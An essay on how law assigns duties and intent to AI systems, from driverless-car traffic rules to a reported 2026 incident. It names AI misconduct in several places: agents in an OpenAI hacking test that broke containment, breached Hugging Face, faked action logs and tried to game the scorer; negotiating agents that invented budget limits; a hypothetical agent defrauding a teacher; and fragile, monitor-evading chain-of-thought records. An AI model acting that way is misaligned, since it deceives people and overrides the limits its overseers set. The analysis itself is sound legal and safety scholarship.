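In February 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, answered a letter from Google asking how federal safety standards applied to a car without a steering wheel or pedals. The standards defined the driver as the occupant sitting behind the steering control, and Google's car had no such occupant. The regulator decided to treat the self-driving system as the driver, reasoning that if no human in the car can drive it, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

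The federal standards bind manufacturers, so the letter gave the software no duties. If a standard requires a warning light that the driver can see, for example, the manufacturer has to provide it. The regulator interpreted some of these standards as allowing Google to send the information to the software instead of displaying it.

Tennessee went further the next year, when the General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 151* (2017) changed the traffic code's definition of "person" to include "an engaged ADS", meaning an automated driving system that is switched on. The bill also made the system the car's driver and operator "when the context requires". As The Drive's *Automated Driving Systems Are Considered People in Tennessee* pointed out, the new definition applied only to the motor vehicle code. Within that code, a rule that drivers must stop at a red light now placed a duty on software. This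 is a small version of O'Keefe's Actual Approach and an exception to the premise that AI systems have no legal duties.

The legislature then reassigned or waived the duties that software cannot perform. It made the adult travelling with a child responsible for the child's seat belt, and made other passengers responsible for their own. It required owners to file accident reports and exempted the system from needing a driving licence. More than half of the Act's 17 sections make adjustments like these. The traffic code covers a single activity, so adding AI agents to the definition of "person" for the whole U.S. Code would presumably take much more work.

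The 2017 Act did not specify where to send a ticket. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 2253* (2026) lets police agencies adopt a procedure for this. It became law on 13 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 2253* (2026). An officer who decides that an automated driving system (ADS) has committed a traffic offence mails a citation to the car's registered owner within 20 business days. The owner can pay the fine or contest it in court. Extra costs may follow if "the ADS is found to have committed the traffic offense".

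NewsChannel 5's *Police in Nashville can now issue Waymo traffic citations under new law* describes several Waymos that had trouble while waiting at a train crossing in Nashville. A couple of them pulled out of their lane and blocked oncoming traffic. If an officer cited one of them under the new Tennessee law, the software would be the alleged offender and Waymo would pay. This resembles making an employer pay for an employee's tort, and it works because Tennessee has given the software a legal duty that an AI agent otherwise lacks.

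Tennessee's rules are not fully consistent. Another section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Tennessee § 55-30-106* (2026), treats the system as the driver for liability purposes only if it is "operated reasonably and in compliance with manufacturer instructions and warnings". If an owner ignores a recall notice and the car runs a red light, it is unclear whether the software or the owner counts as the driver. The same section leaves compensation for injuries to product liability and other existing law, so a court would still have to decide which of the people involved with the car should pay.

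### Texas tries both answers

A 2017 Texas law took the opposite approach to Tennessee's. It avoided the question of whether software could have duties by treating the driving system's owner as the car's operator, solely for assessing compliance with traffic laws. The owner, usually a company, therefore had the duty to stop at a red light. If the car did not stop, the owner broke the law and paid the fine.

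The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) replaced this rule. Since 1 September 2025, the engaged system "is the operator of the vehicle", including for assessing compliance with traffic laws. But the police issue any citation to the car's owner or, if the car carries passengers or goods commercially without a human driver, to the company that holds the state's authorisation.

The new rule may also have a gap. Under the general part of the Texas traffic code, "a person" commits an offence by doing what the code forbids. Texas made the system an operator but, unlike Tennessee, did not define it as a person. A company could argue that nobody commits an offence when its car runs a red light, because the system is not a person and the company was not operating the car. A judge would probably reject this argument, because the legislature clearly intended someone to be held responsible.

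Another section comes close to imposing a duty on the car itself. After a collision, the car, someone acting for it or any human driver must comply with the code's chapter on accidents, which includes duties to stop, exchange information and help the injured. A robotaxi can stop, but a person will usually have to exchange information and help the injured.

For a company like Waymo, the change in 2025 made little practical difference, because the company receives the ticket either way. Who pays matters more when an individual owns the car. The Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* explains that individually owned cars for personal use need no authorisation, so under the statute their owners receive the tickets. An owner asleep in the back seat could have to pay for a mistake in software that he did not write and cannot repair.

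The Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act, a model law that the Uniform Law Commission drafted for states to adopt, gives a driverless car a legal driver. *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act Implications for Alabama* (2022) explains that a company called the "automated-driving provider" designates the vehicles it will take responsibility for and becomes their legal driver. The same legal person then has the duty, commits any violation and receives the penalty, but the scheme depends on a suitable company coming forward.

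### California's notices

California created a way to enforce traffic rules when a car has no driver. Under Assembly Bill 1777, signed in 2024, police officers have been able since 1 July 2026 to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic rule. The notice goes to the manufacturer of the self-driving technology, which for a Waymo taxi is Waymo, not the carmaker.

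The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sets out the steps in its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The officer may speak to the car's remote operator, and then leaves the notice of noncompliance with the registration papers in the car or gives it to a company representative at the scene. The manufacturer has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer has marked the incident as dangerous. If it doesn't, the DMV can restrict or revoke its permit.

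The car website Wheelfront points out that a notice, unlike a ticket, carries no fine. The DMV reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and chooses a remedy. A DMV representative quoted in *Waymos, robotaxis can now be ticketed by California police. But how?* (2026) said that notices go to the manufacturer because it is "responsible for correcting the behavior". This is a good reason, because a fine may persuade a human driver to be more careful, but software that makes illegal U-turns will keep making them until someone changes it.

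The DMV's instructions refer to an "alleged traffic violation" without specifying who committed it. California can leave this open because the manufacturer mainly risks losing its permit, and the DMV can restrict a permit for safety reasons without proving that anyone broke a traffic law. Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) quotes Phil Koopman, a researcher on autonomous vehicle safety, as saying that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, but that a record of violations lets the DMV act on patterns. Waymo's parking tickets support his point about fines.

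The DMV used its power over permits four months after the notices began. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November, the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from California's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

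*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo responded to the order by stopping freeway rides in every market, including places where the DMV has no authority. The company continued to offer rides on ordinary streets.

It is hard to tell whether the notices contributed to this. The DMV's stated reasons were the incidents and the failure of earlier fixes, not the number of notices Waymo had received. The DMV could also suspend permits before the notices existed, and in 2023 it suspended those of Cruise, a rival of Waymo, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The November order is therefore good evidence that permits give a regulator real power over a company, but weak evidence that the notices work.

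### Britain's imaginary driver

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates the human's responsibilities from the company's more carefully than the American laws do. The government planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience with it yet.

Under the Act, every approved self-driving car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible to the government for how the car drives. The Act calls a person in the car who is in a position to take control the "user-in-charge". This person is immune from prosecution for how the car drives while it drives itself, but still has to insure it, and can lose the immunity by not responding in time when the car signals that they must take over. For journeys with no user-in-charge, such as robotaxi rides, a licensed operator has to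 oversee the car.

The Act defines a "traffic infraction" as something the car does that would have been an offence if done by an individual in control of it. This definition puts the Fictive Approach into statute. California's SB 53 uses a similar comparison only for catastrophes, but the British Act will use it for red lights and speed limits. The government can respond to an infraction by fining the company, ordering it to correct the problem or compensate people, or suspending its authorisation, but the infraction does not make the car or the company guilty of the driving offence. Criminal penalties apply to the company's own wrongs, such as giving the regulator false information about safety.

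The British Act also counts a car as driving "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. A car that occasionally crossed a solid white line could therefore keep its approval, though regulators still have to decide how often is acceptable. Any test of law-following AI would need a similar threshold.

### Why cars were an easy case

These laws differ on whether the driver is the software, the owner or an imaginary human, but under all of them the company that runs a robotaxi faces the consequences of the car's mistakes. Legal theory seems to have mattered less than some facts about cars that made the problem easier.

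Any officer who sees a Waymo make an illegal turn can use its number plate to find out who owns it, and Tennessee also requires the registration to identify the car as self-driving. An email has no equivalent of a plate. The retired teacher who paid for nonexistent espresso machines may know only an email address that a person or an AI system created that morning. A legislature could require AI agents to register, as several scholars have proposed, but an unregistered agent would be harder to spot than a car without a plate because it may look like any other customer.

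The car also determines what counts as one driver. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software did not reliably recognise construction zones. A traffic court does not have to decide whether this was one bad driver or 3,900, because it deals with one car on one road, while the DMV can restrict the whole fleet through a single permit. When an AI agent copies itself to write to a thousand teachers, there is no such physical unit to count.

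A robotaxi company needs the state's permission to operate and has a valuable business to lose. Waymo develops the driving software, runs the service and can update every car at once. The developer and the principal of a general-purpose agent are usually different, and neither generally needs a licence to use one. The principal in the espresso-machine case is more like the private car owner in Texas, who is held responsible for the software's mistakes but cannot repair it. If the principal had downloaded the agent's model and run it on his own computer, the developer might not be able to repair or stop it either.

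Finally, most traffic offences do not require intent. A driver who runs a red light has broken the law even if he was distracted, so a court needs to know only what the car did and what colour the light was. It can usually establish both from video and the car's records. Wire fraud, by contrast, requires a scheme to defraud, which a camera could not have recorded in the espresso-machine case.

Even on the road, this advantage has limits. In May 2026, a Waymo drove through a freeway construction zone with a couple inside and police chasing it. One passenger told CBS News that there were police in the distance "and it sped up". A human driver who did this might be charged with evading the police, which in California requires intent to evade. None of the American laws described here provides a way to decide whether the Waymo intended to evade the police.

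## How can a law that requires intent apply to an AI?

Suppose Congress made AI agents legal actors and extended every criminal statute to them. A prosecutor who charged the agent that sold nonexistent espresso machines might still be unable to prove the crime. Most crimes require both an *actus reus*, the conduct that the law forbids, and a *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind. The agent's false email to the retired teacher is the conduct, but it is unclear whether software can have the state of mind.

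The Model Penal Code distinguishes four mental states:

- Purpose: the person's conscious object was to do the act or bring about the result.
- Knowledge: the person was aware of the relevant facts, or practically certain that the result would follow.
- Recklessness: the person consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
- Negligence: the person should have been aware of such a risk but was not.

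All of these except negligence depend on what was actually in the defendant's mind, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out. Their test case is a misdemeanour in the Code, the deceptive business practice of "mak[ing] a false or misleading written statement for the purpose ...". To convict the espresso-machine agent, a court would have to find that it wrote to the teacher to get her money, and that it either knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

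The verdict could depend on how the agent came to write the email. It might have opened the principal's stock list, found no espresso machines there, and offered them to the teacher anyway. Or it might never have checked the list and made up the 200 machines in a warehouse, since language models sometimes invent plausible details. The teacher loses $4,000 either way, but the agent seems to have lied in the first case and may only have made a mistake in the second.

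### Can software have a mental state?

Ayres and Balkin describe AI programs as agents without intentions. If they are right, an AI agent could never commit this offence, even if the Code expressly applied to AI agents.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that many mental states in law are plausibly functional, meaning that having one depends on how a thing works rather than on what it feels. An intention, for example, arguably consists largely of a plan or disposition to do what furthers some end and avoid what would frustrate it. Developers try to train such dispositions into their models. So someone can doubt that the agent feels anything and still accept that it intended to get the deposit. Arbel and colleagues likewise use words like "want" in what they call "a purely behaviorist sense".

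The Model Penal Code's references to a "conscious object" and to "consciously" disregarding a risk seem to count against this reply, but the drafters were probably distinguishing deliberate acts from inadvertent ones. A jury that convicts a human fraudster has to decide whether he knew he was lying, but it doesn't have to decide what knowing it felt like.

The 2025 workshop on law-following AI had a session on the dispute between realists and interpretivists. Realists try to establish a subject's actual mental state, as the subject experiences it. Interpretivists attribute whatever mental state gives the most "coherent explanation for future behavior". The philosopher Daniel Dennett called a similar strategy the intentional stance. Most people adopt it when they play chess against a computer, because they assume that the program wants to win and predict its moves from that.

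In an informal poll, participants split evenly between realism and interpretivism about humans, but most favoured some form of interpretivism about AI systems. Many were sceptical of attributing mental states to AI systems at all. The poll is weak evidence of what lawyers in general think, since O'Keefe and colleagues report that just over forty scholars from several disciplines attended. But some participants apparently thought that a human's real state of mind matters, while for an AI system the best interpretation of its behaviour is enough. An AI agent's developer, who might have to pay damages after a conviction, could reasonably ask why the agent is held to a looser test.

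Under interpretivism, a court can at least investigate how the agent behaved. If the teacher asked when her machines would arrive and the agent sent her an invented tracking number, the best explanation is that the agent wanted her money and knew there were no machines. If it instead asked the principal for the warehouse's address, it probably "believed" the machines were real.

O'Keefe and colleagues think a court doesn't need to decide whether either view is true. They would choose whichever way of attributing mental states best protects life, liberty and the rule of law. They accept that attributing none might be best, but doubt it. If an agent repeatedly tries to persuade a vulnerable person to send money to its principal, they expect only "the philosophically persnickety" to deny that it intended to get the money.

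Under the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, "purposefully manipulative techniques" include manipulation by an AI system even when no human intended it, so the purpose can apparently be the system's own. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a case about a chatbot that allegedly caused a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The court took seriously the argument that protected speech must come from a human who chose to express something. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the court did not decide whether the chatbot had intentions of its own.

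### Inputs and instructions

Courts cannot look into a defendant's mind, so unless he confesses, a jury has to infer what he knew from what he did and what he had seen. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest doing the same with AI agents. One possible rule they give is that an AI system "knows" any information that somebody entered into it while it was running. They might extend this to information that the developer used in fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) or that appeared frequently in the original training data. The law similarly treats companies as knowing what is in their own records.

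This rule works well if the log shows that the agent opened the stock list, and so knew there were no machines. It is harsher if the agent read 3,000 pages of supplier contracts to find one price, and a clause on page 2,140 cancelled the delivery. A human who had skimmed the contracts could honestly have missed the clause. Extending the rule to training data seems worse, because a model has usually read many popular claims along with their denials, and the rule would imply that it knows both.

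If the agent never checked the stock, its inputs contain nothing about espresso machines, which is evidence that it had no basis for writing that there were 200. A court would normally call a human salesman reckless for this, since people generally know when they are making things up. It is less certain that a language model registers when it is doing so.

Instructions are better evidence of purpose than of knowledge. The principal told the agent to make money, which is evidence that it wrote to the teacher to obtain property, but nobody told it to lie. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider a developer's training methods highly relevant. If the developer had trained the agent to be honest, this would presumably count in the agent's favour, as good character does for a human defendant, without settling the matter.

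*Operational Agency* uses similar evidence, substituting an AI system's "goal-directedness" for *mens rea*. It compares a system's goals to a company's policies, from which courts can infer the company's intent. For example, if a developer rewarded a system during training for getting round copyright protections, the paper would treat this as direct evidence of a specific intent to infringe. But the reward seems to be at least as good evidence of the developer's intent. The approach would also not help with the espresso-machine agent, whose goal was lawful.

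### Recorded reasoning as testimony

Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this record to a person's written explanation of what he was doing and why. If the agent wrote that the stock list was empty but the deposit would arrive before the teacher asked about delivery, the court would have something close to a confession. The sentence would also help prove intent, because tort law treats a person as intending a result if he knows it is substantially certain to follow.

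An AI's written reasoning may not be what led to its action. In one experiment that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, researchers gave language models some solved multiple-choice questions, arranged so that the right answer was always (A). This made the models more likely to choose (A) on the next question, but the pattern did not appear in their explanations. A human witness can also be wrong about his own motives, but lawyers can cross-examine him and have long experience of how people deceive themselves.

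Recorded reasoning may also be getting less informative, and a court could hardly use an unreadable record as testimony. According to Gizmodo, a mid-2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers described the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its model GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Fortune (2026) reports that part of this reasoning is not in natural language, although OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, criticised the publication that first reported this for causing undue alarm.

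These problems affect innocent-looking records more than guilty-looking ones. An agent has little reason to write down a plan to cheat the teacher unless the plan is related to what it does next. But an agent whose record contains no such plan may still have cheated her. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore advise caution about inferring innocence from a lack of guilty thoughts.

Using these records in court could make them less reliable. A developer that had to pay damages whenever its agent wrote something incriminating would have a reason to train the agent to write innocent-sounding records, which would be cheaper than training it not to cheat. The developer might even do this unintentionally. Companies have a similar reason to tell employees to be careful what they put in emails.

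### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain how an AI system's internal calculations relate to concepts that people understand. They can see all the numbers in a model, but they mostly do not know what the numbers mean. O'Keefe and colleagues hope this research will eventually show whether a model foresaw a consequence, which corresponds roughly to knowledge, and whether it treated the consequence as a reason to act, which corresponds to intent.

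The philosopher David Chalmers has challenged researchers to build a "thought logging" system that would record an AI system's beliefs, desires and probability estimates over time. A court could use such a log to tell whether the espresso-machine agent had lied or made a mistake, because the log would show whether the agent believed the 200 machines existed when it wrote about them. This would be better evidence than courts have about what a person believed.

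No such system exists yet for a model that could run a business. Even if one did, experts for the two sides might disagree about whether a pattern of numbers amounted to a belief that the machines were in the warehouse. The court would also need the exact version of the model that sent the email, which the developer might have replaced by the time of the trial.

### Judging an agent as courts judge a company

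Companies have no minds of their own, but American courts convict them of crimes that require intent, normally by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company. Diamantis (2016), in *Corporate Criminal Minds*, argues that this method leads courts to acquit some guilty companies and convict some innocent ones.

One of his examples is a ferry that sailed with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. The company that ran it was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, but no single employee had been careless enough for manslaughter, so the court found the company not guilty. In another case, a lobbyist for Sun-Diamond Growers of California defrauded his employer to make illegal payments to politicians who were his friends. An appeals court upheld charges against the company, even though it thought the company looked "more like a victim than a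 perpetrator".

Diamantis would have jurors treat the company as a single defendant and ask which mental state best explains what it did in the circumstances. He cites psychological research suggesting that people already think about groups this way. Bradley (2016), in *Corporate Intent and Corporate Crime*, finds this persuasive because people blame companies much as they blame individuals. The approach could also save work, since a court would no longer have to assess the mental state of every employee involved, according to an argument quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Columbia Law School Associate Mihailis Diamantis on Corporate Criminal Minds*.

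O'Keefe and colleagues propose a similar inquiry for AI agents. A jury could consider the agent's instructions, its general tendencies, behaviour its developer or user had tolerated, its recorded reasoning, any scientific evidence, and the details of the incident. In the espresso-machine case, the jury might hear that the agent had opened the stock list, that its chain of thought did not mention the list, and that it had sent invented tracking numbers to three earlier customers whose complaints the principal ignored. No single fact would be conclusive, but together they make an honest mistake very unlikely.

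The proposal's weakness is that the jury would decide whether the agent had "an objectively unreasonable attitude toward legal constraints and the rights of others", not whether it knew its statement was false. An agent could have such an attitude and still sincerely believe in the machines. It would be better to give the jury the same evidence and keep the statute's knowledge requirement.

Another objection, from the legal scholar Erin Sheley, is that jurors' intuitions about mental states are unreliable when the defendant is not human. She was writing about companies, but the point is probably stronger for AI agents. A company consists of people, whose motives jurors understand. An AI agent can write like a person while working quite differently, so jurors may read honesty into a friendly email or malice into a curt one.

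### Leaving out the mental element

The remaining option is to stop asking about the agent's mind. An AI agent that never made false or misleading statements to get someone's property would never commit the deceptive business practice, whatever its mental states. O'Keefe and colleagues think public policy should focus more on whether agents make harmful false statements than on whether they are morally to blame. They suggest a separate criminal code for AI agents, with offences that omit some mental elements or replace them with something observable. Such an offence could keep its old name with an asterisk, as in "deceptive business practice*".

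A new offence with no mental element would make the espresso-machine case easy, because the email was false and brought in $4,000. Most traffic offences already work this way. But if the new offence required only a false statement, it would also cover an agent that had relied on a supplier's faulty stock list. Developers might respond by training agents to qualify every sentence, which would make the agents less useful to customers.

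O'Keefe and colleagues have a version that avoids this problem. The agent would commit the offence only if a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive abilities would have expected the harm. The agent with the faulty list would be innocent, but the agent that invented the machines would be guilty, because any reasonable person would expect a customer to lose money by paying for goods the seller had no reason to think existed. This test is close to a negligence standard, and it uses the same imaginary human as the Fictive Approach.

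Lawmakers could not rewrite every crime like this, because in some crimes the mental element is almost the only thing that makes the conduct wrong. Suppose the agent orders 200 espresso machines on credit and the principal's business fails before he pays. This is fraud if the agent never intended to pay, but an ordinary bad debt if it expected to. The order looks the same in either case when the agent places it, so an offence without the mental element would have to cover both or neither.

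O'Keefe and colleagues are not confident that any one of these approaches is best, but they are more confident that one of them, a combination, or something they have not thought of will handle most cases. That seems plausible for the deceptive business practice, provided that someone has kept the agent's logs. It is less plausible for attempts and conspiracies, where there may be little outward conduct to infer intent from.

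### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay argue that lawyers do not need to know whether AI systems really have intentions. In their view, legal intent is a tool for deciding who is responsible for what. It has a different function in each area of law and has never simply described what was in someone's mind.

In contract law, intent separates binding promises from idle talk. In Lucy v. Zehmer (1954), Zehmer signed an agreement to sell his Virginia farm and later said he had been joking. The court made him sell it because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. In criminal law, intent helps determine how much blame someone deserves, but courts usually infer it from conduct. They also treat a person who deliberately avoids learning the truth as if he knew it. In tort law, a person can intend a harm without wanting it. In Garratt v. Dailey (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a chair just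 before a woman sat down. The court held that he could be liable for battery if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been.

These cases show that courts often manage without direct evidence of anyone's thoughts. They give weaker support for attributing intent to something that may have no thoughts, because Zehmer and the boy both had minds, and the courts were deciding how much their mental states mattered or how to prove them. Corporate crime is a closer precedent, though even there the intent usually starts with an employee.

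### Two experiments on AI agents

To find out whether AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of intent, Gervais and Nay ran two experiments.

In one, they told an agent to build a small web service with a login system, and then sabotaged its work. Software it needed was missing, it lacked permission to open files, another program was using its network port, or a settings file became corrupted halfway through. They ran 50 trials, randomising the order and severity of the failures. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never replaced its goal with a different one. When a command failed, it almost never just repeated it, and instead tried something else, such as switching to another programming language. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of failure occurred together than when the obstacles were mild, apparently because it abandoned its original plan instead of trying to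 patch it.

Gervais and Nay compare this to the evidence in criminal cases, where a defendant who keeps adapting his methods to reach the same result is probably not acting by accident. The comparison is fair but limited, because the agent had only one assignment and no obvious reason to prefer another. Fifty trials is also a small sample. An agent that changed its goal in 5 percent of trials would still have about an 8 percent chance of keeping the same goal in all 50.

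In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence. One had to keep the cost down, stay flexible and obtain the source code. The other had to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither received a model contract or advice on tactics. All 100 negotiations ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the permitted rounds, and the contracts contained terms that nobody had suggested to them.

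The agents also deceived each other by making up budget limits and claiming cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Gervais and Nay conclude that such deception is a predictable result of giving an agent a goal and letting it choose the means. They call it consistent but do not count how often it happened.

The negotiation experiment is more relevant to the espresso-machine email. Persistence suggests that an agent is pursuing a goal, but the prosecutor also has to show that it knew it was saying something false. An agent that claims a budget limit it doesn't have is making up a fact to get a better deal, which is roughly what happened to the teacher. Still, the experiment does not show whether the agents represented these limits as false or just produced what negotiators usually write. American law also tolerates many bluffs about budgets, so a court might not treat even deliberate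 false claims like these as fraud.

Gervais and Nay acknowledge that they tested only some kinds of behaviour in controlled conditions, and that their results do not represent all AI systems or establish consciousness or moral agency. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. Gervais and Nay present this as a further sign of how autonomous AI systems have become, but it is also a good reason for other researchers to repeat the experiments.

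### When to treat an AI's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay propose that courts and regulators consider five factors:

- Autonomy: did the system choose its own methods, without human control at the time?
- Persistence: did it keep pursuing the same goal when it met obstacles?
- Reliance: did its design encourage people to trust it?
- Opacity: is it impossible to explain or reconstruct what it did?
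- Context: did somebody deploy it in a high-risk field such as finance or health care, or among vulnerable people?

The espresso-machine agent scores high on autonomy because the principal only told it to make money. The email encouraged the teacher to trust it, though it is unclear whether that was part of the agent's design. A court would need the logs to judge persistence and opacity. The context might also count if the agent chose retired people because they were easier to persuade.

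Opacity and context are poor evidence of intent. An agent is no more likely to have meant something because nobody can explain its behaviour, and a lie about espresso machines is no more deliberate if the buyer is vulnerable. These factors are better understood as reasons to hold someone liable without proof of what the agent intended. Gervais and Nay would probably accept this description, since they say the factors do not establish intent in a metaphysical sense. They also expect results to differ between areas of law, so an agent's conduct could be intentional enough for a civil claim but not for a conviction.

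Even when the conduct counts as intentional, Gervais and Nay would not hold the AI system responsible for it. Depending on the case, they would hold responsible the developer, the company that deployed the system, whoever built it into a larger product, or the user. They argue that an AI system cannot itself be guilty of a crime because it cannot be blamed or punished in a morally meaningful way. They also deny that their approach effectively makes AI systems persons, because it gives them no rights and a finding of intent in one area of law does not carry over to the others.

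The teacher's fraud claim against the principal depends on attributing the agent's knowledge to him, and the five factors could help a court decide when to do that. Attributing the knowledge would be a reasonable basis for returning her $4,000 but a poor one for treating him as a criminal.

In criminal cases, Gervais and Nay would therefore look at the decision to use the agent. A person is reckless if he knows about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead anyway, even if he doesn't foresee exactly how the harm will happen. As evidence accumulates that agents deceive people to reach their goals, companies will find it harder to claim they were unaware of the risk. A court might treat a company as knowing about the risk if it refused to test an agent to avoid finding out. Legislatures could also make it a crime to deploy a dangerous system without adequate controls, even if nobody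 is hurt. But Gervais and Nay warn against stretching *mens rea* too far, and think civil liability and regulation will often be more suitable.

Under this approach, the prosecutor has to prove that a human was aware of the risk, rather than what a machine was thinking. That would probably be difficult to prove of the principal in the espresso-machine case, who may never have heard that AI agents make things up. It would be easier to prove of a developer that had watched its own agents make up budget limits in a hundred test negotiations and released them without any safeguard.

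## Did anyone break the law when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, several hundred AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, and the company did not intend them to attack anyone else. As in the espresso-machine email, a lawful instruction led to conduct that would probably be a crime if a human did it. But this case has a real victim, and investigators could read what many of the agents wrote while deciding what to do.

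### What the agents did

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting a particular security flaw. OpenAI ran it in an environment that was not supposed to have open internet access. The company turned off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure what the models could do without them.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

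Many of the agents had tasks that may be impossible. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from this group. So the agents looked for ways to cheat. They had already worked out the hidden data, but they thought the automated scorer would check how they had got it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But the scorer made no such check, so they could have cheated without attacking anyone.

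The agents ran commands on 41 of the systems that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also obtained internal login credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. According to the security expert Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests.

### What OpenAI had said and what it knew

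OpenAI told each agent to attack its target only through the assigned flaw, and that it would fail if it used another method. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to do anything involving Hugging Face. But some agents received assignments from other agents, and METR thinks they may have treated these as instructions.

OpenAI had several warnings that its agents were getting out of control:

- On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
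- On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found.

OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face. It says that the leaders responsible for handling such incidents did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical, saying that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

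A research paper with OpenAI co-authors had also described agents straying from their assignments on this test. According to seldo's *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the paper reported in May that GPT-5.5 had captured the hidden data 210 times, but that 90 of these did not count because it had used the wrong flaw. Using the wrong flaw is a much smaller departure from the assignment than attacking another company. Together, these facts are good evidence that OpenAI should have expected its agents to break out of the test, but weak evidence that anyone there knew the agents would break into Hugging Face.

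### The federal computer crime law

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. 1030. Its most general offence has three parts:

- Who: the offence applies to "whoever" does the forbidden act.
- Conduct: the person accesses a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond the access they have, and thereby obtains information from a "protected computer". This term covers almost any computer connected to the internet.
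- Intent: the person accesses the computer intentionally.

A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years in more serious cases, such as when the information is worth more than $5,000.

The Act defines "person" with a list that ends in "legal or other entity". A prosecutor could argue that an AI agent is an "other entity". The argument is weak, because everything else on the list is a human being or an organisation. If it fails, the agents had no duty under the Act not to break into Hugging Face, and the Law-Grounding Problem applies to them in full.

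### If humans had done it

Two law firms have compared the attack to the same acts by a human. Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a human who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to get into another organisation's systems would certainly commit a crime. Mishcon de Reya thinks the reported acts would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act "if performed by a human actor". Both say the actual case is harder because no human directed the acts.

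The imaginary humans have to know what the agents knew. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the AI did not know it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's later evidence suggests that many agents knew they had no permission. One of them wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the attack malicious and did not take part. A third decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using credentials it had no right to.

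METR is less sure how common this awareness was. It checked samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts for it, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Still, METR found no attacking agent that concluded the attack was a legitimate part of its task. A hypothetical human attacker would also gain nothing by saying he had not wanted to break anything, because the basic offence does not require damage.

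So the Fictive Approach gives a fairly clear answer for the agents that got into Hugging Face's private systems, but a less clear one for some of the others. On 11 July, one agent read four files of stolen data that had already appeared on a public Hugging Face page. A federal appeals court held in hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn (2022) that looking at public web pages is probably not access "without authorization". A human who only read the files might therefore be innocent, though he could be guilty of conspiracy if he had agreed to help the others.

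This analysis gives Hugging Face no claim under existing federal law, because the humans in it are imaginary. It would matter under a developer-liability statute like the ones proposed in Rhode Island, because Hugging Face could then argue about what the agents did and knew without having to prove what anyone at OpenAI intended.

### If the agents had legal duties

If Congress had made AI agents legal actors and extended the Act to them, a court could find that the agent that wrote about having no authorisation had violated its own duty if it went on to attack. Its recorded reasoning would be unusually direct evidence of intent. The agents researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contain faked entries, but METR found only small tests of this kind. The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning.

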